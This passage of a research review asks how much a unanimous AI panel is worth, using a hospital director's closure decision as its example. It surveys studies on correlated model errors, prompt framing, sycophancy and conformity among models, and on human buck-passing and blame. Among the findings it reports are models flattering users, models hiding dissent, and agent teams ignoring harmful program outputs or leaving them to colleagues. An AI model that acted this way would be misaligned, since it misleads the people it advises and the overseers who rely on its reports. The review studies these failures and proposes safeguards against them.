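For an AI panel, the equivalent of a bad line-up is a flaw in the question or the facts supplied with it. Suppose that 5 percent of summaries like the director's are so incomplete that every system recommends closure, whatever the right answer is. In the other cases, each system is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. Suppose also that, before she asks, closure is as likely to be right as wrong. If three systems all recommend closure, there is about a 90 percent chance that it is right. If five all recommend it, the chance is 88 percent, and if ten do, it is 75 percent.

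This depends on the advisers being fallible. If each system were right 99 percent of the time, ten matching answers would be unsurprising, and closure would be right with a probability of about 95 percent, roughly the same as with two matching answers. The paradox is therefore a reason to suspect unanimity on hard questions, where competent advisers normally disagree, but not on easy ones such as the capital of France.

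### When agreement is informative

Unanimity among models is weaker evidence than it would be if they erred independently, but models are still usually right when they agree. The most direct evidence of this comes from tests that compare a panel's accuracy when unanimous with its overall accuracy.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) gave four models from different companies the same problems and compared their final answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human readers counted as correct. In the Colombian law results, all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, so a unanimous answer was right at least 95 percent of the time, even if the models agreed on a wrong option for all five.

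| Questions | Models | Majority answer right, all questions | Right when unanimous | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 4 | 95.6% | 99.5% | Liu |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | at least 95% | Manrique and colleagues |
| Relations between sentences | 9 | 72.0% | 90.9% | Kohli |
| Graduate-level science | 4 | 36.9% | 76.9% | Liu |
| Broad academic knowledge | 4 | 45.8% | 70.2% | Liu |

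Unanimity improved the odds of a correct answer in every row, but it would have improved them far more if the models had been independent. In Kohli's test, nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time when they all agreed.

The results were best in mathematics because there are many ways to get a numerical answer wrong. Models that make different mistakes end up with different numbers, so a match is strong evidence that neither made a mistake. In science, Liu found that the four models sometimes applied the same wrong convention, such as giving a quantity in the unit textbooks normally use. Agreement is even weaker evidence on yes-or-no questions, such as "Should the unit close?", because any two systems that get one wrong give the same answer.

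Asking several models is also better than asking one model several times. On a set of 30 hard competition problems, Liu's four models got 70 percent right with one answer each, while a single model got only 43 percent right by majority vote over 32 attempts. A model that misunderstands a problem once tends to misunderstand it again. Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mostly examined this kind of self-agreement, using 265,000 answers from three versions of GPT-4.1. More consistent answers were more often right, but the link was weak. When the largest version gave the same answer to a difficult science question at least 80 percent of the time, that answer was wrong in 48 percent of cases.

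A panel of models is usually no more accurate than its best member. On medical questions in *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote of 12 models scored 88.0 percent and the best single model scored 88.3. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a five-model panel beat the best single model on bioengineering questions, 92.5 percent to 90.0, but the researchers had picked that panel using the same questions they scored it on. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026), a program trained to weigh the answers of three open models beat the best of them by 4.6 percentage points, but a plain majority vote of the three did worse than the best model. Voting helps most when the models are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, or when nobody knows which of them is best. A program like Kallem's must be trained on past questions with known answers, and a hospital director has few earlier closures to train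 it on.

All these tests had an answer key. On questions of interpretation, models can agree with one another and still differ from people who know the subject. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified why school pupils were struggling in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the agreed human classification. The human classification could be wrong in places, but the models' scores with one another would be just as high if it were right throughout.

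AI systems can also give the same answer for very different reasons. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), pairs of models gave the same answer to clinical questions 81 percent of the time on average, yet the medical concepts they cited overlapped by only 9 percent. The paper favours the explanation that models attach plausible reasons to answers they arrived at in some other way. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had reached the same answer by independent routes. If one of the director's systems recommended closure because of the midwife shortage and another because of a predicted fall in births, she would have two arguments to check, and either could fail without affecting the other.

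## How far can the convener shape the agreement?

The hospital director can truthfully say that five systems agreed and still mislead people, because she controlled almost everything that led to the agreement. She chose the systems, worded the question, wrote the summary of the facts, and decided how often to ask, when to stop and what to report.

### Which systems answer

Suppose six suitable systems exist and the director wants a panel of three. She can choose from 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 panels. If she asks all six systems and they split evenly, one of the 20 panels is unanimous for closure. If four favour closure, four panels are unanimous for it, and if five do, ten are. In each case she can truthfully announce that three systems agreed.

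If the director picks the panel after seeing the answers, she can produce a unanimous one even when the answers contain no information. If a fair coin toss decided each system's answer, three systems that she had named beforehand would all favour closure 12.5 percent of the time. But at least three of the six would favour it about 66 percent of the time, and she could then pick three that did.

Real systems share many of their errors, so they disagree less often than coin flips would, which leaves the convener less to choose from. But the choice of model still matters on contested questions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), four models tested a hypothesis on each of three datasets, in about 5,000 separate runs. On two of the datasets, models given the same instructions differed substantially in how often they found the hypothesis supported.

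A convener who chooses both the model and the wording has even more room to shape the agreement. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used 18 models to label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, then tested whether groups of texts differed. Where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt still produced a statistically significant difference in 94.4 percent of cases. Each of these results came from a single model. Finding several models that agree is harder, but a convener can try many different panels.

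### How the question reads

If one wording makes all the systems favor the same answer, the director doesn't need to be selective about which ones she asks. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models, with no contact between them, on a voting puzzle that set each voter's interest against the group's. The models chose one option 4.3 percent of the time under one wording and 68.8 percent of the time under a logically equivalent wording.

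The effect is smaller, but still considerable, in ordinary advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about medical, financial, career and legal decisions. They described the same odds as either a chance of success or a chance of failure, and asked seven models to answer yes, no or "uncertain". The answer changed in 32.4 percent of cases. Only 0.6 percent were reversals between yes and no, and the most common change was from "uncertain" to no when the prompt mentioned failure. A director is therefore unlikely to turn a firm no into a yes by reframing the odds, but she could make a hesitant panel appear decided.

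In Chandramouli and Gernand's *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), the models chose between a certain outcome, such as saving 200 of 600 people, and a gamble. They chose the certain outcome 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the wording mentioned losses instead of gains. The paper also cites a contrary result from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), in which conversational models were sensitive to such wording but reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were not. The reasoning models' insensitivity probably doesn't extend to advice, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, changed their answers in about a third of Zhang and colleagues' cases.

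Even a question with no obvious slant can favour one answer. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat or which job to take. He tested both options in every decision, so a model's own preference cancelled out. The models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48 percent of the time on average. Agreement fell to 31 percent when the prompt named both options and rose to 71 percent when the wording was "Should I go with Luna?" "Should the unit close?" resembles the wording that drew the most agreement, and most people would call it neutral.

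The models also leaned towards the user's stated view. Asking "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by an average of 24 points, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Many newer models resisted "Luna is the better choice, right?" but still went along with a plain statement of preference. These were low-stakes questions with no right answer, so the numbers may not carry over to hospital closures, but the tendency is widespread. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant change since 2024. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), seven models judged people's conduct more leniently when replying to them directly than when assessing it independently.

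A director who writes "we have provisionally decided to close the unit" is telling the truth, and may well get more agreement for it.

### What evidence and instructions they receive

True facts can also sway a panel if they all favor one option. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, models could read short cards about the options before choosing, and most of the added details counted against the gamble. Under the loss wording, GPT-4.1 chose the certain outcome 38 percent of the time with no cards and 96 percent with four. Part of that rise may come from a change in the prompt's format, and GPT-4o-mini's choices changed much less. Still, a summary that gives the unit's costs in detail and the ambulance times in half a sentence could have a similar effect, even if it contained no errors.

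Instructions can change the conclusions AI systems draw from the same evidence. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The prompt gave some copies a pro-immigration belief and others an anti-immigration one, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each copy tried 100 statistical analyses and reported one. The two groups tended to reach opposite conclusions. The gap between them was 72 percent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. The two groups still disagreed when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any link between immigration and welfare attitudes.

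The reports looked respectable. Across this and three other questions, 86 percent passed an AI review for major errors. In a sample of 40, 31 were passed by at least two of the three human experts on their panel.

Bertran and colleagues found a weaker effect when they only called a hypothesis plausible or implausible, which changed their models' conclusions only modestly. The gap was much larger, at 34 to 66 percentage points, between models told that the hypothesis was implausible and models told to hunt for support. An instruction such as "make the strongest case for closure" is therefore a bigger worry than a hint of the director's opinion, though it is easier to spot if anyone sees the prompt.

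### Whether they see one another's answers

Letting the systems talk to each other can improve an answer, because one may notice what the others missed. It can also turn disagreement into unanimity without adding any evidence. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked small open models questions such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. After a model answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Models switched to the peers' answer in 8 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the model. When Ni and Zou hid the model's own first answer from it, the rate for the most resistant model rose from 8 to 89 percent.

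Ni and Zou also examined the models' internal activity and often found a detectable trace of Spain, the fact behind the original answer, in models that had switched to "Rome". This suggests that agreement after a discussion can overstate how far the systems converged, though it doesn't prove that the models privately disagreed.

Other experiments found less conformity. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models a wrong answer from seven peers, and the models adopted it 13.3 percent of the time. This rose to 16.7 percent when the peers were labeled as members of the model's own group and fell to 7.6 percent when they were labeled as members of another. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the original 13.3 percent to 6.7 percent.

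Human opinion may influence AI models more than other models' answers do. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026), four models answered reading questions after learning that nine others had all given the same wrong answer. They gave that answer 36.5 percent of the time if the nine were human experts and 16 percent if they were other language models. Their error rate was 10 to 12 percent when they saw no other answers. A director who truthfully mentions that her senior doctors favour closure might therefore sway an AI panel more than if she showed its members each other's replies.

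Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when discussion can rescue a group that starts out mostly wrong. In their mathematical model, an agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability c. If it does, it adopts the majority's answer as its own with probability a. Open disagreement corrects mistakes at a net rate γ. In each round, a small correct minority therefore gains in proportion to (1 − c)γ and loses in proportion to ca. It grows only if c is below

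c* = γ / (γ + a)

With invented values of 0.2 for γ and 0.3 for a, c* is 0.4, so the minority dies out if agents hide their disagreement more than 40 percent of the time.

The researchers then tested nine real language models, comparing what each said in the discussion with what it answered in private. Instructions to value cohesion made the models hide disagreement more often, and instructions to be honest made them hide it less. The more they hid it relative to c*, the less discussion improved on a simple vote. With reasoning switched on, models were also more likely to adopt the majority's answer in private, and they gained less from discussion. An instruction such as "Please work towards a shared recommendation" could remove the objection that the director most needs to hear, even though it sounds like ordinary good management.

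### When agents divide the work

A convener might instead give each agent part of the job, with one examining costs, another staffing and a third birth numbers. Members of such a team answer different questions, unlike those of an AI panel, but the director could still say that they had all approved the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents running on the same model. All the models came from one company, Anthropic.

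One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a balance. Either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers did the job. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two.

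The transcripts suggest why. Team members tested the finished program less often, so they noticed fewer harmful results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. Some left the problem to a colleague, argued that it needed no fixing, or ignored it. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the average gap, but the researchers did not assign them at random, so this does not prove that they caused it. They explained much less of the gap in a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. The ranking of the models also changed in that task, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

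Group chats and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. In the hospital, each agent could do its own part well, but none would check the ambulance times unless assigned to.

### Repeating, stopping and summarising

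Language models vary their answers from one run to the next, so a director who dislikes one result can ask again. If each run of the question through five systems has a 10 percent chance of unanimous support for closure, the chance of getting it at least once in ten runs is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. With 20 runs the chance is about 88 percent. If she then says "I put the question to five systems and all five recommended closure", she is describing a real run and omitting the others. The calculation assumes the runs are independent. If the systems nearly always repeat their answers, asking again helps her much less.

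Deliberation gives the director the same opportunity within a single run, because she can choose when it ends. In the North Carolina mock trial, the three chatbots were split at the start and unanimous 13 minutes later, so the reported result depended on when they stopped. If a director lets a split panel keep talking but ends the session as soon as everyone favours closure, closure is the only outcome that can become final.

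Whoever writes the summary can present differing answers as agreement. If three systems recommend closure and two are uncertain, the writer can accurately say that "none of the five systems opposed closure". "All five recognised the case for closing" is also accurate if the two uncertain answers listed some arguments for it. Having another AI system write the summary doesn't remove this problem, particularly if that system knows what the director wants. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, the analysis each agent chose to report fitted its assigned belief better than the average analysis in its last round of work did.

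### Shaping the result without meaning to

A convener can shape the agreement without planning to. A director deciding whether to close a unit might find the first answers vague, rewrite the question to be clearer, drop a system that seemed confused, and stop when the answers looked sensible. If she already believes the unit should close, she will be quicker to find answers that recommend closure sensible. She would honestly remember the discarded runs as drafts.

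Baumann and colleagues found that, even when nobody was aiming for a wrong conclusion, reasonable choices led to one for about 31 percent of hypotheses with the best models they tested. They also warn that an outsider can hardly tell a manipulated analysis from an honest one afterwards, so safeguards need to be in place before the answers come in.

### Which safeguards help

Having an outsider choose the systems before anyone has seen an answer removes the advantage of having 20 panels to pick from, but it doesn't address the wording of the question. The director would also have to fix that in advance, ideally with someone who opposes the closure. She could also borrow from Parikh's design and ask about each option in a separate chat, which would expose any system that agrees both that the unit should close and that it should stay open. For questions that involve odds, Zhang and colleagues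 found that rewriting the odds in one standard form cut the share of changed answers from 34 to 7 percent in a test with three models.

Reporting every run would show whether the convener had repeated the question and stopped when the panel agreed. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and publish every combination they try. Miao and colleagues go further and propose the m-value, the probability that another plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A convener could run a similar check by putting the question to many panels in many wordings and reporting how often they were unanimous for closure. If only one in ten were, the public would know that "all five agreed" was an unusual result.

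Assigning one system to dissent is less dependable than it sounds. Among people, a single ally makes it much easier to resist a wrong majority. But in Soffer and colleagues' experiment with models, a correct dissenter from the majority's own group made almost no difference, and when the majority belonged to the model's group but the dissenter did not, conformity rose to 21.4 percent. It is probably better to collect every system's answer separately first, and to send the dissenter's objections to a person as well as to the other systems. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also suggests a rule, still untested, that no system may change its position without evidence from outside the group.

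*SWAY* (2026) found that telling the systems not to flatter the user isn't enough either, but that making them reason through the opposite case brought their lean toward the user close to zero in most models. The systems still can't argue from facts they never received, so someone other than the director, perhaps one of the midwives, would have to check her summary before the panel reads it.

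## What does agreement do to the person who consults the panel?

Although the hospital director can shape her panel's agreement, it can also affect her. Suppose she was leaning towards keeping the maternity unit open, and all five systems recommended closing it. She might change her mind because she takes five matching answers as a sign that she was wrong. Psychologists call this conformity, and it can be entirely sincere. Or she might have dreaded the choice and welcome the panel because it spares her from deciding alone. This is moral buck-passing, which means handing a morally difficult choice to someone or something else to avoid bearing it oneself.

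The director closes the unit whether she is sincerely conforming or passing the buck, so an outsider may not see the difference. If she is sincerely conforming, she cares how good the advice is and should reconsider if she learns that the five systems share many of their errors. A director who is passing the buck mostly needs the advice to exist, and might prefer not to hear about its errors. Researchers have studied conformity with panels of several AI systems, but the experiments on buck-passing described below each used a single system.

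### Following a unanimous panel

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran an online experiment in Japanese with 348 people. Each participant looked at 50 profiles of real people and made one type of prediction: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. Participants gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and gave a final answer.

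Each adviser was a decision tree rather than a chatbot. A decision tree is a simple program that reaches a prediction by applying a series of tests to the profile. A language model then turned the tree's main reasons into a few readable sentences. Every tree was right on exactly 70 percent of the cases, while the participants' first answers were right 64 percent of the time on average.

The table shows what happened with three advisers when a participant's first answer differed from the majority's. The last two columns cover only cases where the participant was right and the majority was wrong.

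| Prediction | Switched to a unanimous panel | Switched to a 2–1 majority | Kept a correct answer against a unanimous panel | Kept a correct answer against a 2–1 majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

Unanimity roughly doubled the rate at which people switched answers. It also made them much less likely to keep a correct answer when all three advisers were wrong.

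Tsuchiya and Baba call this overreliance, but following a unanimous panel was often sensible. Unanimous advisers were more accurate than the participants, and participants who had first disagreed with a three-adviser panel ended up right slightly more often when it was unanimous than when it was split. But they could hardly tell a correct unanimous panel from a mistaken one. In the income task, participants dropped a wrong answer for a correct unanimous panel 90 percent of the time, and a correct answer for a wrong one 79 percent of the time. In the reoffending task, the figures were 54 and 58 percent. Participants did better with five advisers, following correct unanimous panels on reoffending 68 percent of the time and wrong ones 42 percent. All these figures are noisy, probably because each person saw only a few unanimous mistakes.

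One dissenter among five advisers also made people switch less often. Switching fell from 67 to 38 percent for reoffending and from 65 to 42 percent for dating. It fell from 88 to 74 percent for income, but that drop was not statistically clear. A lone dissenter did not reliably help people keep a correct answer. The rate at which they did so rose from 20 to 51 percent for income and fell from 58 to 50 percent for reoffending, and neither change was statistically clear. When the advisers split three to two, their advice no longer improved people's accuracy.

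People also became surer of their answers after reading unanimous advice and less sure after a 2–1 or 3–2 split. With a 4–1 split, their confidence barely changed. So if an assistant summarises four recommendations and one objection as "broad agreement", the director may end up more certain than if she had read all five answers.

The number of advisers mattered less than whether they agreed. Three advisers improved accuracy over one in the income and dating tasks, but five did not improve it further, and larger panels did not consistently make people rely on the advice more. Giving the advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone did not change how much people relied on them.

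Participants gave different reasons for switching. One wrote that when the advisers kept disagreeing with them, "the majority seemed more correct", while another felt they "had to go along". Psychologists call the first reaction informational conformity, because the person treats other people's answers as evidence, and the second normative conformity, because the person wants to fit in. The experiment doesn't show which was more common. People who felt more pressure from the AI switched more in only one of nine groups, and those who thought the AI was more intelligent than they were switched more in two.

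Buck-passing probably played little part, because the profiles came from old datasets and a wrong answer hurt nobody. A director who also wants to avoid the decision might follow a panel more readily than the participants did.

### Watching the systems come round

Lee and Lee put each of 127 participants from Britain and the United States into a group chat with three agents running on GPT-4o. Participants rated their opinion and their confidence before the chat and after each of its four rounds. In one version, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. The third version also began with one opponent and two supporters, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

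On factual statements, people's opinions changed fastest and furthest when three agents opposed them throughout. This does not isolate the effect of agreement, because three opponents also make more arguments than one. These participants also became confident sooner than those with two supporters. When the agents changed sides one at a time, confidence rose later but ended higher than among participants whose two supporters never switched. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual convergence can feel like accumulating evidence even when the information stays the same. A director who watches five systems debate until they agree on a recommendation may end up more confident than the arguments justify.

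The effects were smaller and less consistent on questions of value, such as policy preferences. So the panel might more easily persuade the director that births will fall than that a rural unit no longer deserves its subsidy.

When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held more firmly to their original view. Some dismissed supportive agents as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously. Others became suspicious when an agent changed sides without explaining why. Agreement seems to persuade people only if they believe the advisers reached it independently.

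### Who feels responsible after taking the advice?

Following a panel does not necessarily make people think the panel is responsible. Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants how strongly they agreed that the AI was responsible for a decision's outcome, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Average answers ranged from 0.97 to 1.72, and panel size made no significant difference. In the reoffending task, one participant wrote, "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility."

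One result suggests that a panel can weaken people's sense of having decided for themselves. In the income task, people with three advisers were less likely than people with one or five to say they had decided on their own initiative. But this was the only significant result among thirty comparisons (ten questions in each of three tasks), and one or two would be expected by chance alone.

*Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes evidence that AI advice can even make people feel more responsible. In three experiments, more than 400 managers considered whether to use sensitive personal information about job candidates to make recruitment more effective. They took more responsibility for a possible ethical violation when an algorithm had recommended it than when the human resources department had. The difference disappeared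 in morally neutral situations. The article's explanation is that a manager can share responsibility with colleagues, who are also moral agents, but not with software. On this account, the director would feel less responsible after consulting a committee of doctors than after consulting five chatbots.

People can say they are responsible for a decision without acting on that responsibility. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* argues that AI reduces users' sense of responsibility. In a study it describes, respondents using self-driving cars generally accepted responsibility for what the car did, but the more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to follow the situation closely enough to take over. Likewise, the director might sincerely say "the decision was mine" without having checked the ambulance times.

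### Handing over a hard choice

None of these people could hand the decision to someone else. Research on moral buck-passing covers what happens when people can, and it began with delegation to other humans. Steffel and colleagues (2016) found that people delegate more when they are choosing for others, especially when every option is bad, and that they care less about the delegate's expertise than about whether the delegate can take over responsibility. Closing a maternity unit is this kind of choice, because the director decides for other people and both options have serious drawbacks.

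Most people say they do not want machines to make moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, tested whether people still feel that way when they have to make such a decision themselves. Across two studies, 5,639 people faced a choice between donating $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria and donating $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. In the versions with real stakes, the researchers carried out the decision for one participant in ten. Participants could choose a donation or delegate the choice, some to an AI system and others to another participant. Those who delegated would never learn which donation was made.

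In the first study, whose participants were mostly students, 17 percent delegated the decision when the delegate was an AI system and 6.75 percent when it was a person. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 percent. Most people kept the decision, but those who found it hard delegated it more often. In the second study, 41 percent of those who called the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 17 percent of those who called it very easy.

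People may have delegated to the AI because they thought it would choose better. In the first study, 44 percent of those who delegated to it gave this reason, while 19 percent said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4 percent expected a better decision and 44 percent wanted to hand over responsibility. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that people delegated to AI mostly because they trusted it, whereas they delegated to a person to avoid responsibility.

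Hüholt and Szech suspect that the trust was partly an excuse. They had told participants nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was. The AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated the people others were reluctant to delegate to. In the second study, some participants faced a real donation and others an imaginary one. Participants delegated to AI more often when the donation was real (29.7 percent against 25.9), but to a person less often (15.9 against 20.7). Those who could delegate to AI also rated its ability to make such decisions higher when the donation was real (2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale). Among those whose possible delegate was a person, the rating of AI was 2.47 either way.

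The researchers assigned these conditions at random, so the difference in ratings can't just reflect who already liked AI. It fits the idea that people talk themselves into trusting an adviser when they need one. But the difference is small, and the higher ratings could have come from people thinking harder about AI when something depended on it. The experiment only partly supported the earlier work on bad options, because delegation did not significantly increase when participants had to choose which of two donations to destroy.

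Those who delegated felt less responsible, by about 0.76 points on a five-point scale, and the gap was about 0.24 points larger when the delegate was an AI. Delegating may have made them feel less responsible, or people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate. But people who kept the decision felt slightly more responsible if they could have delegated to an AI than if they could have delegated to a person. This may explain why the managers in the Poznań article, who also kept the decision, felt more responsible after an algorithm's advice. The hospital director keeps the decision too, because the unit stays open until she signs. To get the relief that delegation seems to bring, she would have to persuade herself that the panel had decided.

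An AI system may help people shift responsibility even if it decides nothing. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman used a dictator game, in which each participant divided $10 between themselves and a stranger who had no say. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code, although this made the experiment much longer. Around 35 percent did so, and they gave significantly less than the others.

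People with a more generous disposition involved ChatGPT more often, which counts against the idea that gifts were smaller only because selfish people chose to use it. Tontrup and Sprigman's explanation is that taking more than a fair share bothers generous people most, so they gain most from feeling that someone else did it. Participants who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it. If their explanation is right, a conscientious director could be more tempted to convene a panel than a callous one, who would not need help to close the unit.

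### Do recommendations give judges cover?

These experiments involved small sums and anonymous strangers. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines real bail decisions in Kentucky, for which judges can face public blame. Defendants who cannot pay money bail may stay in jail, but a judge who doesn't require it may later have to explain why a defendant missed court or committed another crime.

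Kentucky used a short checklist to score each defendant's risk. A court officer telephoned the judge, described the case, and could say whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants, but it made no recommendation about high-risk ones. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The scoring method stayed the same, so Albright could compare decisions before and after the recommendation in about 131,000 cases.

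In Albright's model, a judge requires money bail if

P(detention) × C(detention) < P(misconduct) × C(misconduct)

The left side is the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, multiplied by how bad that would be for the judge. The right side is the chance that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or be rearrested, multiplied by how bad it would then be for the judge to have been lenient. Suppose the left side is 0.5 × 3, or 1.5, and the right side is 0.2 × 10, or 2, so the judge requires money bail. If a recommendation to be lenient means the judge would take less of the blame, the 10 might fall to 7. The right side is then 1.4, and the judge releases the same defendant without having learned anything new about the risk.

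Judges who already knew that a defendant was low or moderate risk would learn nothing from a recommendation based on that same label. This counts against the rival explanation, that judges simply learned from the advice. In the model, learning would mean changing their estimate of P(misconduct), and without that change these judges' decisions should have stayed the same.

Before the law, judges released about 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and the recommendation raised this rate by about 15 percentage points. The rate did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation.

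The law also began requiring officers to mention the risk level, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time, which would support the learning explanation. Albright estimated how often this happened by comparing defendants on either side of the border between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same. Defendants just on the low side were 7.9 percentage points more likely to receive leniency before the law and 9.9 points more likely afterwards. The ratio of these figures suggests that judges were already using risk levels in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 percent, Albright found that the recommendation itself increased leniency by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for defendants near the border between moderate and high risk. Of defendants just above that border, 16 percent avoided money bail, so this was a relative increase of 30 to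 40 percent.

Albright also looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could see without a label that these defendants were low risk, and had already released 66 percent of them without money bail. The recommendation still raised the rate by about 15 percentage points.

This is good evidence that judges were not just learning the risk labels. It is harder to rule out that they were learning about the risk itself. The label "moderate" did not specify how many such defendants would miss court or be rearrested. When a law recommended leniency for all of them, judges might have inferred that the number was lower than they had thought.

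Ruling out learning also does not prove that judges wanted cover. They may have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature, came to agree that jailing people who could not pay was wrong, or did not want to bother giving a reason. Any of these would also increase leniency without changing the predicted risk. Albright's preferred explanation, quoted in McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), is that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". In a later abstract, Albright says only that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", which fits the evidence better.

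Evidence from judicial elections gives the blame explanation some support. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards. If they had followed the recommendations because they had learned something about risk, the change would have lasted past the election. But detention is also the safer choice for judges who fear bad publicity, so they might have detained more people before an election even without recommendations.

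The effect in Kentucky may not have lasted. The Intercept (2020) reports legal scholar Megan Stevenson's finding that releases without money bail rose by 13 percentage points at first, but judges later returned to their old habits. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) puts the rise in actual releases among low- and moderate-risk defendants at only four points, from 63 to 67 percent, with wide differences between judges. The smaller rise is compatible with Albright's larger figures, because many defendants pay their bail and are released. But if the recommendation gave judges valuable protection, it is odd that they stopped using it.

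Any protection Kentucky's judges got came from the legislature as much as from the checklist. They did not choose the checklist, write its questions or decide which scores should lead to release, so they could truthfully say that elected lawmakers had told them what to do. The hospital director picked her own panel and wrote its question, and no lawmaker asked her to follow the answer.

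## Does citing AI advice reduce the blame that others assign?

Judges in Kentucky may have followed a bail recommendation because they expected to be blamed less if a released defendant committed another crime. They were right only if the public is more forgiving of officials who follow advice. Researchers have tested this with AI systems by describing a harmful decision to observers, varying the AI system's part in it, and measuring how much they punish or blame the person in charge. Nearly all of these experiments involved a single AI system, and their results conflict.

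### Experiments that found more leniency

*Hiding Behind Machines* reports a 2019 experiment with 149 participants at a German university. Each solved ten visual puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. The delegate was another person in the room for about half the participants and an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people did for the rest. The researchers picked one of the chosen answers at random, and a third person earned extra money if it was right. The third person could raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to 40 units, with ten units worth one euro.

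When the answer was wrong, choosers in the machine group gained an average of 8.53 units if they had relied on their own work and 12.96 if they had delegated to the machine, a difference of about 44 cents. Delegating to a person made little difference (7.29 units for own work, 8.26 for delegating). In all four cases, people on average added more money than they took away, even though the answer was wrong.

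It is less clear that a machine protects people better than a human delegate does. The gain from delegating was 4.43 units with a machine and 0.97 with a person, but the researchers did not test the difference between those gains. Judging from the significance levels they reported, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five. Participants also did not seem to expect any protection, since they did not delegate to the machine significantly more often than to a person (56 percent against 46).

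*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) examined how people punish decision-makers who receive advice but make the choice themselves. The decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset programme. Some of them first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, that recommended one of the two options. Then 633 Americans judged every combination of advice and choice. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

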